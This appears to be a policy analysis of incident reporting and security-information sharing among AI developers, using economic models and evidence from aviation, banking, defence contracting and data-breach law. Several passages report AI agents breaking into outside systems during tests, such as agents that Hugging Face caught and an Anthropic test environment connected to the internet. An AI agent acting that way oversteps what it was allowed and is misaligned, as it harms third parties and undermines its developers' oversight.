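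Gordon and colleagues proposed that a sharing organisation charge each member for the other members' actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy. Each firm would then take the others' security as seriously as its own. The organisation would need to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects its risk. The Frontier Model Forum, which depends on its members for money, is unlikely to charge OpenAI for losses from a breach at Anthropic. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a sharing centre for AI with a more modest requirement: the centre must show members that it is useful to them, or they will gradually stop participating.

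### When competitors gain from sharing

Rivalry can also encourage sharing, according to *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005). The paper models two firms that sell similar products. The firms first decide how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices.

A firm that shares security information may lose customers if the information leaks and they learn of a breach. But customers who know that the firms are cooperating on security may trust both of them more, so up to a point, each firm gains by helping its rival. If firm 1 shares, firm 2's customers become more confident and firm 2 can raise its price, which lets firm 1 raise its own price a little too.

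Gal-Or and Ghose found that firms share more security information when they are larger and when their products are closer substitutes, because close competitors gain the most from weaker price competition. One firm's sharing also encourages the other to share and to invest more, the reverse of the free-riding result. But if sharing makes customers less willing to buy from the partner, neither firm shares anything. Even when firms do share, they share less than would be best for society.

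The large AI developers seem to fit the favourable case, since they are big and sell similar products. But the result depends on customers knowing about the sharing and being reassured by it. A business that buys access to a model can see that its supplier has joined the Frontier Model Forum, but not what the supplier tells the other members. A developer could therefore reassure its customers by joining, yet share very little.

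The price effect also creates a legal problem. Gal-Or and Ghose recommend letting firms coordinate on security but not on prices, because customers would lose if a sharing body became a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes an antitrust exemption along those lines for information that companies exchange to prevent, investigate or mitigate risks from the most advanced models. The exemption is modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

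### Audits and fines in Laube and Böhme's model

When companies must report to a government, they no longer need a commercial reason to share, but they may still disobey. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, analysed this problem in a workshop paper that became a 2016 journal article of the same title. Their players are a regulator and two firms. The model runs in this order:

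1. Each firm decides how much to spend on security.
2. An attack may succeed, and a breach at one firm makes a breach at the other more likely.
3. The breached firm may or may not notice.
4. If it notices, it decides whether to report. Reporting costs it c, in paperwork and lost reputation.
5. The regulator audits some firms at random. An audit always finds a breach, and a firm that did not report it pays a fine s as well as c, because the news is now out.

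A firm that notices a breach can report it and pay c, or stay silent and pay c plus a fine, s, if it is audited. If the chance of an audit is a, the firm reports when c is no more than the expected cost of silence, a × (c + s), so a must be at least c ÷ (c + s). Without audits, no firm reports, however large the fine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions low compliance with some mandatory reporting, for example of bad reactions to vaccines, and a lack of audits may be one reason.

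If the fine equals the cost of reporting, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Laube and Böhme calculated that this would mean 40,000 audits in Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees. A fine ten times the cost of reporting would reduce the number of audits to about 7,300.

They found that a mandate with audits lowers total costs when breaches spread easily between firms, reporting is cheap, firms miss few breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into advice that protects others. They had no evidence that real authorities are good at this, and considered such laws questionable without it. But their total includes only the costs to firms. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital, or someone uses a stolen model in an attack, the harm is mainly to people outside the industry. Counting that harm would make a mandate look better than it does in the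 model.

The auditor in Laube and Böhme's model also cannot tell whether managers hid an unreported breach or nobody noticed it, so it fines the firm in either case. No fine solves this problem. At the lowest audit rate that makes firms report, a firm that missed its breach pays on average exactly as much as one that found and reported it. Raising the fine and auditing less often keeps this average the same, but a few firms then pay very large fines for breaches they did not know about.

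A firm that fails to report a breach can plausibly say it didn't know about it. Laube and Böhme assumed that firms miss 20 per cent of breaches, and called that assumption optimistic. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), when Anthropic searched its test logs for agents that had entered real systems, its first scan missed one incident out of four. Four incidents are too few to estimate a rate, but the case shows that a company can miss an incident even when it is searching for them.

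An auditor at an AI developer might do better than the one in the model, because company systems often record who opened an alert and when. But a developer that expects such an audit benefits from having fewer records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that without a duty to document dangers, companies have a perverse incentive to suppress the paperwork. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that something similar already happens in cyber insurance, where firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

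### An invented company decides whether to report

Laube and Böhme's condition is a special case of a broader rule, which allows for government help and for other ways in which an incident can come out. A company reports when

c − b < q × (d + s)

Here c is the cost of reporting, b the value of any help the government gives in return, q the chance that the incident comes out if the company stays silent, d the damage from that exposure, and s the penalty for not having reported. The left side is the cost of reporting, and the right side is the expected cost of silence.

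Suppose that, for a hypothetical company, c is $10 million, b is zero, q is 0.2 and d is $15 million. Without a penalty, silence costs the company 0.2 × 15, or $3 million on average, which is less than c, so it says nothing. It would report only if 0.2 × (15 + s) exceeded 10, which requires a penalty of more than $35 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would make almost no difference.

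The table shows how other measures change the penalty needed, in millions of dollars.

| Change to the invented case | Calculation | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 ÷ 0.2 − 15 | More than 35 |
| The government gives help worth 4 | 6 ÷ 0.2 − 15 | More than 15 |
| A safe harbour halves the cost of reporting | 5 ÷ 0.2 − 15 | More than 10 |
| Whistleblowers raise the chance of exposure to 0.5 | 10 ÷ 0.5 − 15 | More than 5 |
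| Help worth 4, and whistleblowers | 6 ÷ 0.5 − 15 | None |

A government could help a company by identifying its attacker, or by searching a suspect's computer, as the FBI did in the case of the hidden recorder. It has much less to offer when the company's own agent has broken into someone else's system.

A safe harbour lowers c by keeping a report out of lawsuits. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested one to encourage developers to disclose risks early. But *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that companies also under-report because they fear exposing intellectual property, which immunity from lawsuits doesn't address. The protection has to be limited to companies that report. If it also shielded companies that don't report, and reduced the damage from exposure from $15 million to $5 million, the penalty needed in the third row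 would double to $20 million.

The chance of exposure matters most when it is low. If q were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the penalty would have to exceed $185 million. Audits and journalists can both raise q. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models reporters who investigate developers and tell users which products are unsafe. But reporters often depend on employees, because employees are usually the only people outside management who know about an incident.

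*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concludes that a whistleblower programme works better if it pays people, protects them and lets them report anonymously. Every case involves someone who spoke up, so the sample can't show how many employees in similar positions stayed silent. Advocates quoted in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argue that companies monitor themselves more closely when they know an employee might expose them. In the inequality, dismissing a whistleblower lowers q, which makes silence more attractive the next time.

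### Reasons not to look

The inequality applies to a company that already knows about an incident. A company also decides how hard to look for incidents, and a reporting law can discourage it from looking at all.

With a penalty of $40 million, the invented company reports any incident it finds, at a cost of $10 million. If it never searches its logs, the incident still has a 0.2 chance of coming out and doing $15 million of damage, which is an expected cost of $3 million. A law whose deadline starts at discovery adds no penalty, because the company discovered nothing. Each incident that a search would find therefore makes searching $7 million more expensive than not searching, before counting the cost of the search itself. Without the law, the company could find the incident and keep quiet, also at an expected cost of $3 million. The penalty makes the company report the incidents it finds,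 but it also gives the company a reason to search less.

Lawmakers can close the gap by extending the penalty to incidents that a reasonable search would have found. Ignorance then costs 0.2 × (15 + 40) = 11, so searching is worthwhile if it costs less than 1 per incident found.

Such a rule can lead companies to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. Laube and Böhme found this in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, which models firms that divide a budget between the two and pay a fine for any unreported breach, whether or not they knew about it. Higher fines increased only the spending on detection. For AI developers, too much detection seems a smaller danger at present than too little, because slow discovery accounted for most of the delay in both the Medicare and Linwei Ding cases.

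Companies also have their own reasons to look for breaches. Laube and Böhme assume, without data, that an undetected breach costs a firm 25 times as much as a detected one. A gap like that is plausible when a spy is stealing the company's own code, because the company loses more secrets every week the spy goes unnoticed. But when a company's AI agent has entered someone else's network, the network's owner gets most of the benefit of detection. The incentive not to look is therefore strongest for incidents involving AI agents, which victims are also least likely to trace to a developer. OpenAI, for example, started looking for such incidents only after Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents.

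### Why a company investigates too long

A company that intends to report an incident must still decide when. Waiting gives it time to check the facts, but the harm may continue meanwhile, and much of it falls on others. Romanosky (2014) modelled a firm that spends money on preventing a data breach and limiting the damage afterwards, and asked how much of its customers' losses the firm should have to bear. That share also determines how long the firm will investigate before reporting.

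Let h be the total harm from each day of silence, and let the company bear a fraction α of it. Another day of checking is worth v to the company, and v falls as the easy questions get answered. The company reports once v drops below α × h. It would be better overall if the company reported sooner, once v dropped below h.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each day of silence does 5 units of harm, of which the company bears 1. Each day of checking is worth 12 divided by its number, so the first is worth 12, the second 6 and the third 4. After two days, another day of checking is worth less than the harm it allows. But the company weighs each day only against its own share of the harm, so it keeps checking for 11 days. The nine extra days are worth about 18 to the company and do 45 units of harm.

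A fine of 4 for each day of delay would make the company bear the full harm and report after two days. Letting it send a short first report and carry on checking would also lead it to report then, if it did not fear the consequences of an early mistake. It could then keep most of the benefit of 18 without causing the harm of 45.

The risk that someone else will reveal the incident also makes a company report sooner. If that risk is 5 per cent a day and the company would lose 40 from exposure, each day of waiting adds an expected loss of 2, and the company reports after three days instead of 11. This risk may explain why OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack much faster than the Medicare breach.

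The model also suggests that companies will report fastest when they are the main victim, because α is then close to one. OpenAI's quick referral of the hidden recorder to the FBI fits this, though fear that the suspect would flee may also have contributed.

Some delay protects the public. *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes the objection that fast public disclosure reveals a weakness to attackers before the company has repaired it, and that companies may therefore manipulate the facts of an incident to postpone disclosure. A confidential report to a government avoids most of this problem if it doesn't leak.

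### The government's decision to warn

A government that learns of a threat to a developer faces a similar choice. A warning may prevent harm, but it may also expose the source. Let p be the chance that a warning prevents the harm, H the size of the harm, e the chance that the warning exposes the source, and V the value of the source, including the danger to a person's life. The government should warn when

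p × H > e × V

Invented numbers can illustrate the choice in the earlier example of the informant who reports on a bribed engineer. A full warning would have a 0.5 chance of preventing a loss of 100 and a 0.1 chance of exposing a source worth 300. The expected benefit is 50 and the expected harm is 30, so the government should warn.

The agency that holds the information may weigh these losses differently, because it would lose the whole value of the source while the developer would suffer most of the theft. If the agency counts only half of the developer's loss, the benefit of warning falls to 25 and the agency stays silent, much as the company in the last example gave too little weight to harm to others.

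An agency that would withhold a full warning may still send a less detailed one. Suppose the vaguer version has only a 0.2 chance of preventing the theft, but a 0.02 chance of exposing the source. The agency counts a benefit of 10 and a harm of 6, so it sends the warning. Counting the full loss from the theft, the vague warning is worth 14 overall and the full one 20, so the country is better off than with no warning but worse off than with the full one.

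Each extra recipient raises the risk of exposing the source. If each of ten recipients has a 2 per cent chance of doing so, the combined chance is about 18 per cent. Information from companies can leak in the same way. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on exchanges between national AI safety institutes, concludes that detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading developers could leak and make model theft more likely. It also says that the institutes' international network is not currently the best place to share them.

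Companies' decisions to report and agencies' decisions to warn affect each other. Laube and Böhme treat the authority's usefulness to companies as fixed, but it depends partly on whether the authority chooses to warn them. If agencies nearly always protect the source rather than warn companies, b in the reporting inequality is close to zero, and the government needs larger penalties to get companies to report.

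### Models of AI incident reporting

Models written for AI leave out parts of this problem. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) includes a mandatory reporting channel that makes an AI vendor take more precautions. The increase is proportional to μ × ρ, where ρ is the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in usable form and μ measures the threat of enforcement the vendor then faces. A reporting duty with a narrow scope or little follow-up adds almost nothing, because ρ or μ is small.

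The model treats ρ as given, although in practice it depends largely on whether the vendor reports. Harsher enforcement could therefore backfire by discouraging companies from reporting. If μ doubled from 10 to 20 but ρ fell from 0.8 to 0.3 as a result, the product ρμ would drop from 8 to 6.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates incidents at competing AI providers, at a base rate of 20 per cent per round, and links each incident to its provider. It omits whistleblowers and regulators who discover hidden failures during audits. The simulation can therefore be used to study how incidents affect a provider's standing with customers, but not when a provider would hide one.

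A model of banks shows most clearly why results from large industries may not carry over to AI developers. In *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), banks report to a shared detection system that rewards accuracy. Each bank does best by reporting honestly, because its own reports hardly change the number of investigations it has to pay for. That effect is roughly one divided by the number of members, so it is negligible among 1,000 banks but about a fifth among five AI developers, where it could outweigh the reward for accuracy.

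Anonymity also works poorly in an industry with few companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends anonymised reports to a government database, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that a rare combination of details can identify who filed a report. If only five companies could have trained the model in a report, their competitors will probably guess which one it was. A company therefore has more to lose by reporting than it would in an industry with thousands of firms.

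The small number of developers helps in other ways. Laube and Böhme assume that a firm's own report does not protect it, which is reasonable when the firm is one of thousands. But if the same foreign service is targeting all five developers, one developer's report may help the government catch a recruiter who would otherwise have approached that developer again. Each developer can also notice free-riding more easily when there are only four others.

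A regulator could also audit every large AI developer every year, which would be impractical with 80,000 German firms. In Laube and Böhme's model, firms that are certain to be audited report breaches even without a fine, but the model's audits find every breach. An auditor at a large AI developer would face far more records from AI agents than anyone could read. The regulator would probably have to rely on the company's own search, and could then find little that the company had not already found.

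## What reporting rules have done in other industries

Economic models predict that companies will share little without an incentive, and that requiring them to report achieves little unless somebody checks that they comply. Banks, airlines, defence contractors and companies that hold personal data have worked under voluntary reporting schemes or legal duties long enough to test these predictions. Most figures count reports, because nobody has a list of the incidents that companies did not report.

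### Insider cases that companies keep to themselves

CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, worked for years with the US Secret Service and the trade magazine CSO to survey American organisations. The surveys included a question about how these organisations had dealt with incidents caused by insiders.

| How organisations handled insider incidents | 2010 edition | 2017 edition |
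|---|---|---|
| Internally, without legal action or police | 72% | 76% |
| Internally, with legal action | 13% | 13% |
| By notifying law enforcement | 10% | 7% |
| By filing a civil lawsuit | 5% | 5% |

The earlier figures come from CSO's *2010 CyberSecurity Watch Survey* (2010), which had 523 respondents, and the later ones from the Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Overview* (2017), which had 510. For the 2010 edition, CSO emailed its own readers and members of the Secret Service's electronic-crime task forces. These people think about security more than most managers do, and some were detectives, so a random sample of companies might have shown even fewer calls to the police.

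The insider incident that respondents to the 2010 edition mentioned most often was someone exposing private information by accident, which the police could do little about. Neither edition gives a separate figure for theft or espionage, so it would be wrong to conclude that companies hide three-quarters of espionage cases.

In the later edition, organisations also gave their reasons for not referring cybercrimes, by insiders or outsiders, for legal action. For 2016, 44 per cent said they could not identify the culprit, 40 per cent that the damage was too small to justify prosecution, and 32 per cent that they lacked evidence. Only 7 per cent mentioned bad publicity, 7 per cent liability and 5 per cent competitors. Respondents may have preferred to give more respectable reasons, but the answers hardly changed over five years. If respondents were roughly honest, a promise of confidentiality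 would persuade fewer companies to report than the economic models imply.

An AI developer might say the damage was too small to report if an engineer had uploaded a few files, but it could not say so if it had lost its model weights. Being unable to identify a suspected spy is a poor reason not to call the FBI, because the FBI may be able to identify them.

A larger government survey suggests that companies often report losses they regard as theft. The Bureau of Justice Statistics asked a national sample of businesses about incidents in 2005 and found that 15 per cent of those that detected a computer-security incident had reported it to law enforcement. More than half of the victims of cyber theft, which included embezzlement and fraud, had done so, compared with 6 per cent of the victims of cyber attacks, such as viruses. The survey is old, and a business that loses money to fraud may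 need a police report for its insurer. Even so, the gap suggests that an AI developer is more likely to call the police about an employee who steals from it than about an AI agent that has accessed someone else's website without permission.

These surveys also miss every incident that the company never noticed. CERT keeps a separate collection of insider cases, drawn largely from court papers, press reports and interviews. In its cases of stolen intellectual property, the theft lasted 15.3 months on average, and the true average may be longer because the collection includes only cases that were eventually caught. Linwei Ding's uploads from Google, which went on for almost a year before they paused, were not unusually long. About a quarter of the thefts in the collection were meant to benefit a foreign government or organisation.

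### The FBI's view from inside a ransomware gang

In late July 2022 the FBI secretly got into the network of Hive, a gang that locked victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them. Agents stayed until January 2023, taking decryption keys and giving them to victims. Hive had attacked more than 1,500 organisations in over 80 countries, according to the Justice Department (2023), and the keys saved victims from paying $130 million in ransom.

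The operation against the Hive ransomware group gave the FBI the attackers' own list of victims, which surveys lack. Christopher Wray, then the bureau's director, estimated that only about 20 per cent of Hive's victims had reported a problem to law enforcement during the operation, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023).

The other 80 per cent of victims knew they had been attacked, because a ransomware gang tells its victims what it has done, so slow discovery cannot explain why they did not report. Government help was also available, since the FBI could unlock their files for free, but the victims did not know that, and the FBI could not advertise it without alerting Hive. A government that tries to encourage reporting by offering help will sometimes have to keep its most useful help secret.

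Wray's 20 per cent was a round figure given at a press conference, and it covered only one gang. Some foreign victims may have told their own police without the FBI hearing of it. Most of the Hive victims that the FBI helped in America were schools, hospitals and other essential services, many of which have little or no security staff. A large AI developer has lawyers who know whom to call, but it may also have more to hide, so the reporting rate among AI companies could be higher or lower than 20 per cent.

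But the method could work for espionage. If the FBI seized a foreign recruiter's files and found approaches to staff at five AI developers, it could check how many of the five had reported an approach.

### The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA has run a voluntary service called Automated Indicator Sharing since 2016, which lets government bodies and companies exchange malicious addresses and other technical signs of an attack directly between their computers. Membership grew at first, but the quality of the information hardly improved. The DHS OIG (2022), the inspector general of CISA's parent department, found that the number of federal participants rose by more than 15 per cent in 2019 and 2020, and the number of other participants by 13 per cent.

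In a 2024 audit, the inspector general found that the number of participants in the service had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 per cent, according to The Record.

Participation fell by 56 per cent, which cannot by itself explain the loss of indicators unless the heaviest contributors left. The auditors attributed the loss to a "key federal agency" that had stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system (The Washington Times, 2024). CISA also moved the service to a new version in March 2022, according to the SANS Institute, a training organisation that disputes part of the audit. Members left partly because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that would supply information. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog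 says* gives a similar account.

In September 2025, days before the law behind the service was due to expire, CISA still had no final plan for continuing the service, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

The audit measured how much members shared, not how many attacks the sharing stopped. If most of the missing indicators were out of date or duplicates, defenders lost much less than 93 per cent of the benefit. The loss is still a warning for any channel among AI developers, which would have far fewer members. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers six companies, and if lawyers at one of them stopped it from sharing, the others could lose a large part of what they receive.

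### What American disclosure laws changed

California's law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been exposed took effect in 2003, and every other state had followed by 2018. Because states acted in different years, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti did this in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

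The study's main weakness is that it relies on complaints. Many victims never complain, and those who do seldom know how a thief got their details. A new law may also make people more likely to complain, which would hide some of the law's effect. But this is one of the few studies of any reporting rule to measure harm instead of paperwork.

The benefit was modest even though people who receive a warning can cancel a card or watch their accounts. An AI developer's report to a government would help most where the recipient can also act to limit the harm. Services Australia, for example, could close its Medicare portal, and the FBI could arrest an engineer before a flight. Nobody can cancel stolen model weights, so a prompt report of a completed theft would do less good, though it might help other developers stop the same thief.

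*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, compared cyber attacks that listed American companies had disclosed to investors with attacks they had withheld until outsiders discovered them. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent if the company had disclosed it and by about 3.6 per cent if the company had withheld it. The researchers concluded that managers withhold the more severe attacks, and estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is a 40 per cent chance that one has happened.

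Investors may have caused part of the larger fall by punishing the concealment itself, which would make the withheld attacks look worse than they were. The sample also leaves out every withheld attack that stayed secret. Still, the result fits OpenAI's conduct in 2026, when it disclosed the Hugging Face attack much faster than the Medicare breach, which nobody suspected.

The study predates the SEC's four-day reporting rule, which took effect in December 2023. Several companies then used the new form for incidents that they had not yet judged to be material, evidently because they were more worried about reporting late than about embarrassment. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, a senior official at the commission, asked them to report such incidents under a different heading, so that investors could tell which ones mattered.

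### Europe's 72 hours

Since May 2018 European law has required organisations to tell a data-protection regulator about most breaches of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Britain, then in the European Union, is a useful comparison because most reports to its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had previously been voluntary.

Redscan, a security company, obtained records of 182 of those earlier reports, from the year to April 2018. On average, businesses took about 60 days to notice a breach and another 21 days to report it. Redscan sells breach detection, so it has an interest in showing that discovery is slow, and a few very slow companies raise such averages. Still, discovery took longer than reporting, as it did in the Medicare case. A 72-hour deadline that starts when a business becomes aware of a breach could have shortened only the 21-day reporting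 delay.

The number of reports in Britain then rose from about 3,300 in the year from April 2017 to about 14,000 in the first eleven months or so under the new rule, according to the regulator's *GDPR: One Year On* (2019). Most of the increase must have come from incidents that companies would not have reported before, and from some that they reported only to be safe, rather than from a fourfold rise in breaches. The threat of large fines was introduced at the same time as the deadline, so we can't tell from these figures which had the greater effect.

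Breach notifications to regulators across Europe have continued to rise, averaging 443 a day in the year to January 2026, 22 per cent more than the year before, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Organisations may be reporting more readily or suffering more breaches.

Some companies still miss the deadline, often because staff don't pass the news on quickly enough inside the company. Twitter's lawyers in America recognised on 3 January 2019 that a software flaw might be a reportable breach. Staff failed to bring in the data-protection officer, and the Irish company responsible for European users heard only on 7 January. It told the Irish regulator the next day. The regulator decided that the Irish company should have known by 3 January at the latest and fined it €450,000. The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. These two cases don't show how often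 companies report late. The Twitter decision matters for AI developers with offices in several countries because it treats a company as knowing what it would have learned if its own procedures had worked.

The European experience is fairly good evidence of how long AI developers would delay a first report, since their lawyers also tend to wait for certainty. It is weaker evidence about espionage, because a theft of training code may never become known to anyone but the company and the thief, whereas companies that lose customers' data must expect some of those customers to find out.

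### More reports than anyone can use

The strongest practical objection to mandatory reporting is that frightened companies will report everything and officials will miss the important cases. Britain's experience partly supports this. In September 2018 James Dipple-Johnstone, the deputy commissioner, said about 500 organisations a week were calling the regulator's breach line, and roughly a third decided after talking to its staff that they did not need to report. The regulator closed more than 12,000 cases in the first year, and about 82 per cent of them required no further action from the organisation.

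A report that needs no action takes someone's time but may still be useful, because a regulator can only notice a pattern if it sees the ordinary cases.

Banks report on a much larger scale. American law requires them to file a report when they suspect money laundering or other crimes. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade association that wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks that together filed about 640,000 reports in 2017. Law enforcement followed up on 4 per cent of the reports at the median bank. That figure understates how often investigators use the reports, because they can search the database without telling the bank. But banks have a clear incentive to over-report, since they risk a heavy penalty for leaving out a suspicious customer and almost nothing for including an innocent one.

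Officials can also have good reports and fail to act on them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later reviewed records that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had access to. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, but someone would have had to separate those cases from the rest to see the danger.

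Officials could handle the number of reports AI developers would send about human insiders. If five companies each reported a suspicious employee every week, officials would receive 260 reports a year. AI agents could generate far more, because OpenAI alone has billions of test runs to search. If one run in a million contained an unauthorised action, a company with a billion runs would have 1,000 incidents, most of them trivial. A reporting rule for agents therefore needs a threshold, or a way to send minor incidents in batches, more than a rule for human insiders does.

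Officials could also overlook an AI developer's report among those from other companies. CISA's proposed rule for critical infrastructure would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq (2026). A developer's report of a foreign agent on its staff should not wait in the same queue as a water company's report of a computer virus. But having fewer reports does not guarantee that officials will read them quickly. OpenAI's email to Services Australia took 36 hours to reach anyone, even though there were few other reports.

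### Suspicious contacts at defence contractors

American companies cleared for classified work are the closest match to AI developers worried about foreign states. Unlike California's AI law, the rules for these companies require them to report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) even if nothing has been stolen.

The agency publishes annual figures in *Targeting U.S. Technologies*. According to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026), the latest edition, released in September 2026, draws on more than 22,000 suspicious contact reports from fiscal year 2025, in which the agency identified about 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology. That is almost a third fewer reports than the total of over 32,000 that David Cattler, then the agency's director, gave for an earlier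 year, apparently fiscal 2024, according to DVIDS, the military's media service.

| Fiscal year | Reports from contractors | What the agency considered significant |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | No comparable total | 6,026 reports |
| 2021 | Nearly 24,000 | "Thousands" of incidents |
| Apparently 2024 | Over 32,000 | 3,000 to 4,000 "serious" reports |
| 2025 | Over 22,000 | About 2,900 incidents |

The agency counted different things in 2018 and 2021, so the table does not show that reporting quadrupled. The 6,026 reports in DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* for fiscal 2018 were only those in which analysts saw at least an even chance that someone had sought unauthorised access or tried to compromise an employee. The 2021 figure of nearly 24,000, published by HSToday, included every report that contractors sent in.

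The right-hand column is also inconsistent. Cattler's figure is for serious reports, while the latest edition's is for incidents, and several contractors may report the same email campaign. The 2,900 incidents would be a fall if each of the 3,000 to 4,000 serious reports described a different incident, but a rise if those reports described only 2,500 incidents in total. Another agency official, quoted in Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*, gave a figure of 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports out of 30,000 a year, which would make a fall more likely.

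The number of reports and the number of incidents can move in opposite directions. The number of reports depends on how alert employees are, how much training they have had, and how readily security officers forward doubtful cases. The number of incidents depends partly on what foreign states do, but also on how many analysts the agency has and what they count as an incident.

Job applications may explain part of the recent fall in reports. In fiscal 2024 résumés were the most common method that foreign entities used, at 28 per cent of incidents, according to DCSA (2026). A year later the most common method was approaching experts, according to Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry*. In an invented example, contractors forward 12,000 foreign résumés in one year, of which 2 per cent prove to be real attempts, and 20,000 other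 reports, of which 12 per cent do. The agency receives 32,000 reports and finds 2,640 incidents. The next year the contractors forward only 2,000 résumés, of which 2 per cent are again real attempts, and 20,000 other reports, of which 14.3 per cent are. The agency receives 22,000 reports and finds 2,900 incidents. The agency has not given this explanation, but a change in what contractors forward could account for the whole fall in reports.

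The fall could also mean that contractors have become less careful. The agency launched a campaign in January 2026 urging them to file more reports. Fiscal 2025 had already ended by then, so any effect will appear in the next edition.

About one report in eight led to an identified incident in fiscal 2025, far above the banks' 4 per cent follow-up rate, though the two rates don't measure quite the same thing. The agency also checks on contractors, and few other reporting rules have so many inspectors to back them. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the agency carried out over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 and documented over 800 violations. If there were still roughly 13,000 cleared sites, as in fiscal 2018, each would be reviewed about every three years on average.

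Much of this would apply to AI developers. Foreign entities approach contractors' experts with offers of paid consulting, peer review or a conference invitation, and AI researchers receive such offers constantly. The entities are often companies, so employees cannot be expected to recognise when a state is behind them. If several developers reported the same offer, officials could spot a shared recruiter. The number of reports would be manageable, as contractors file fewer than two per site each year.

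The weakness of this system is how slowly the agency publishes its findings for companies. Its analysis of fiscal 2024 came out almost 16 months after that year ended, and its analysis of fiscal 2025 after nearly 12 months. The agency can presumably warn a particular contractor much sooner, but the public record does not show how often it does. An AI developer could not use a year-old list of recruiters' methods to stop a recruiter who is contacting its staff now.

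### Immunity for pilots and controllers

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same place and narrowly survived. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

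In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report their mistakes and promised not to punish them. Few pilots trusted an offer from the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which had no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked that way ever since.

A pilot who has, for example, flown at the wrong altitude sends NASA a report. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the pilot's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. Analysts read the rest, remove details that could identify anyone, and alert the FAA or an airport if they see a hazard. If the FAA discovers the error by other means, the pilot can produce the stamped slip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if these conditions hold:

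- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the error, or of learning about it
- the error was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification
- the FAA had found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years

Pilots and others have sent NASA more than two million reports, and it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the reports. The reports also cannot show how common an error is, because a pilot who fears punishment has more reason to file one than a pilot whose error nobody saw.

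Denmark provides better evidence on immunity. Until 2001 Danish air traffic controllers could be punished for errors they reported. A new law then required them to report within 72 hours, protected those who did, and made it an offence to stay silent or to reveal a reporter's name. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the law to 980 in the first year after it, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg (2003), who described the change for the Danish air traffic service. Many of the new reports concerned small matters, but reports of aircraft getting too close to each other, the most serious kind, rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. That smaller increase is probably the fairer measure, and it still means controllers had been hiding most of these events. Denmark introduced the duty to report and the protection together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

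AI agent incidents resemble aviation errors. An engineer who mistakenly connects a test environment to the internet, as happened at Anthropic, is much like a pilot who misreads an altitude. Other developers could soon make the same mistake and would benefit from hearing about it. A neutral body could collect such reports, as NASA does for aviation, but it would have more trouble hiding a reporter's identity because there are so few AI developers.

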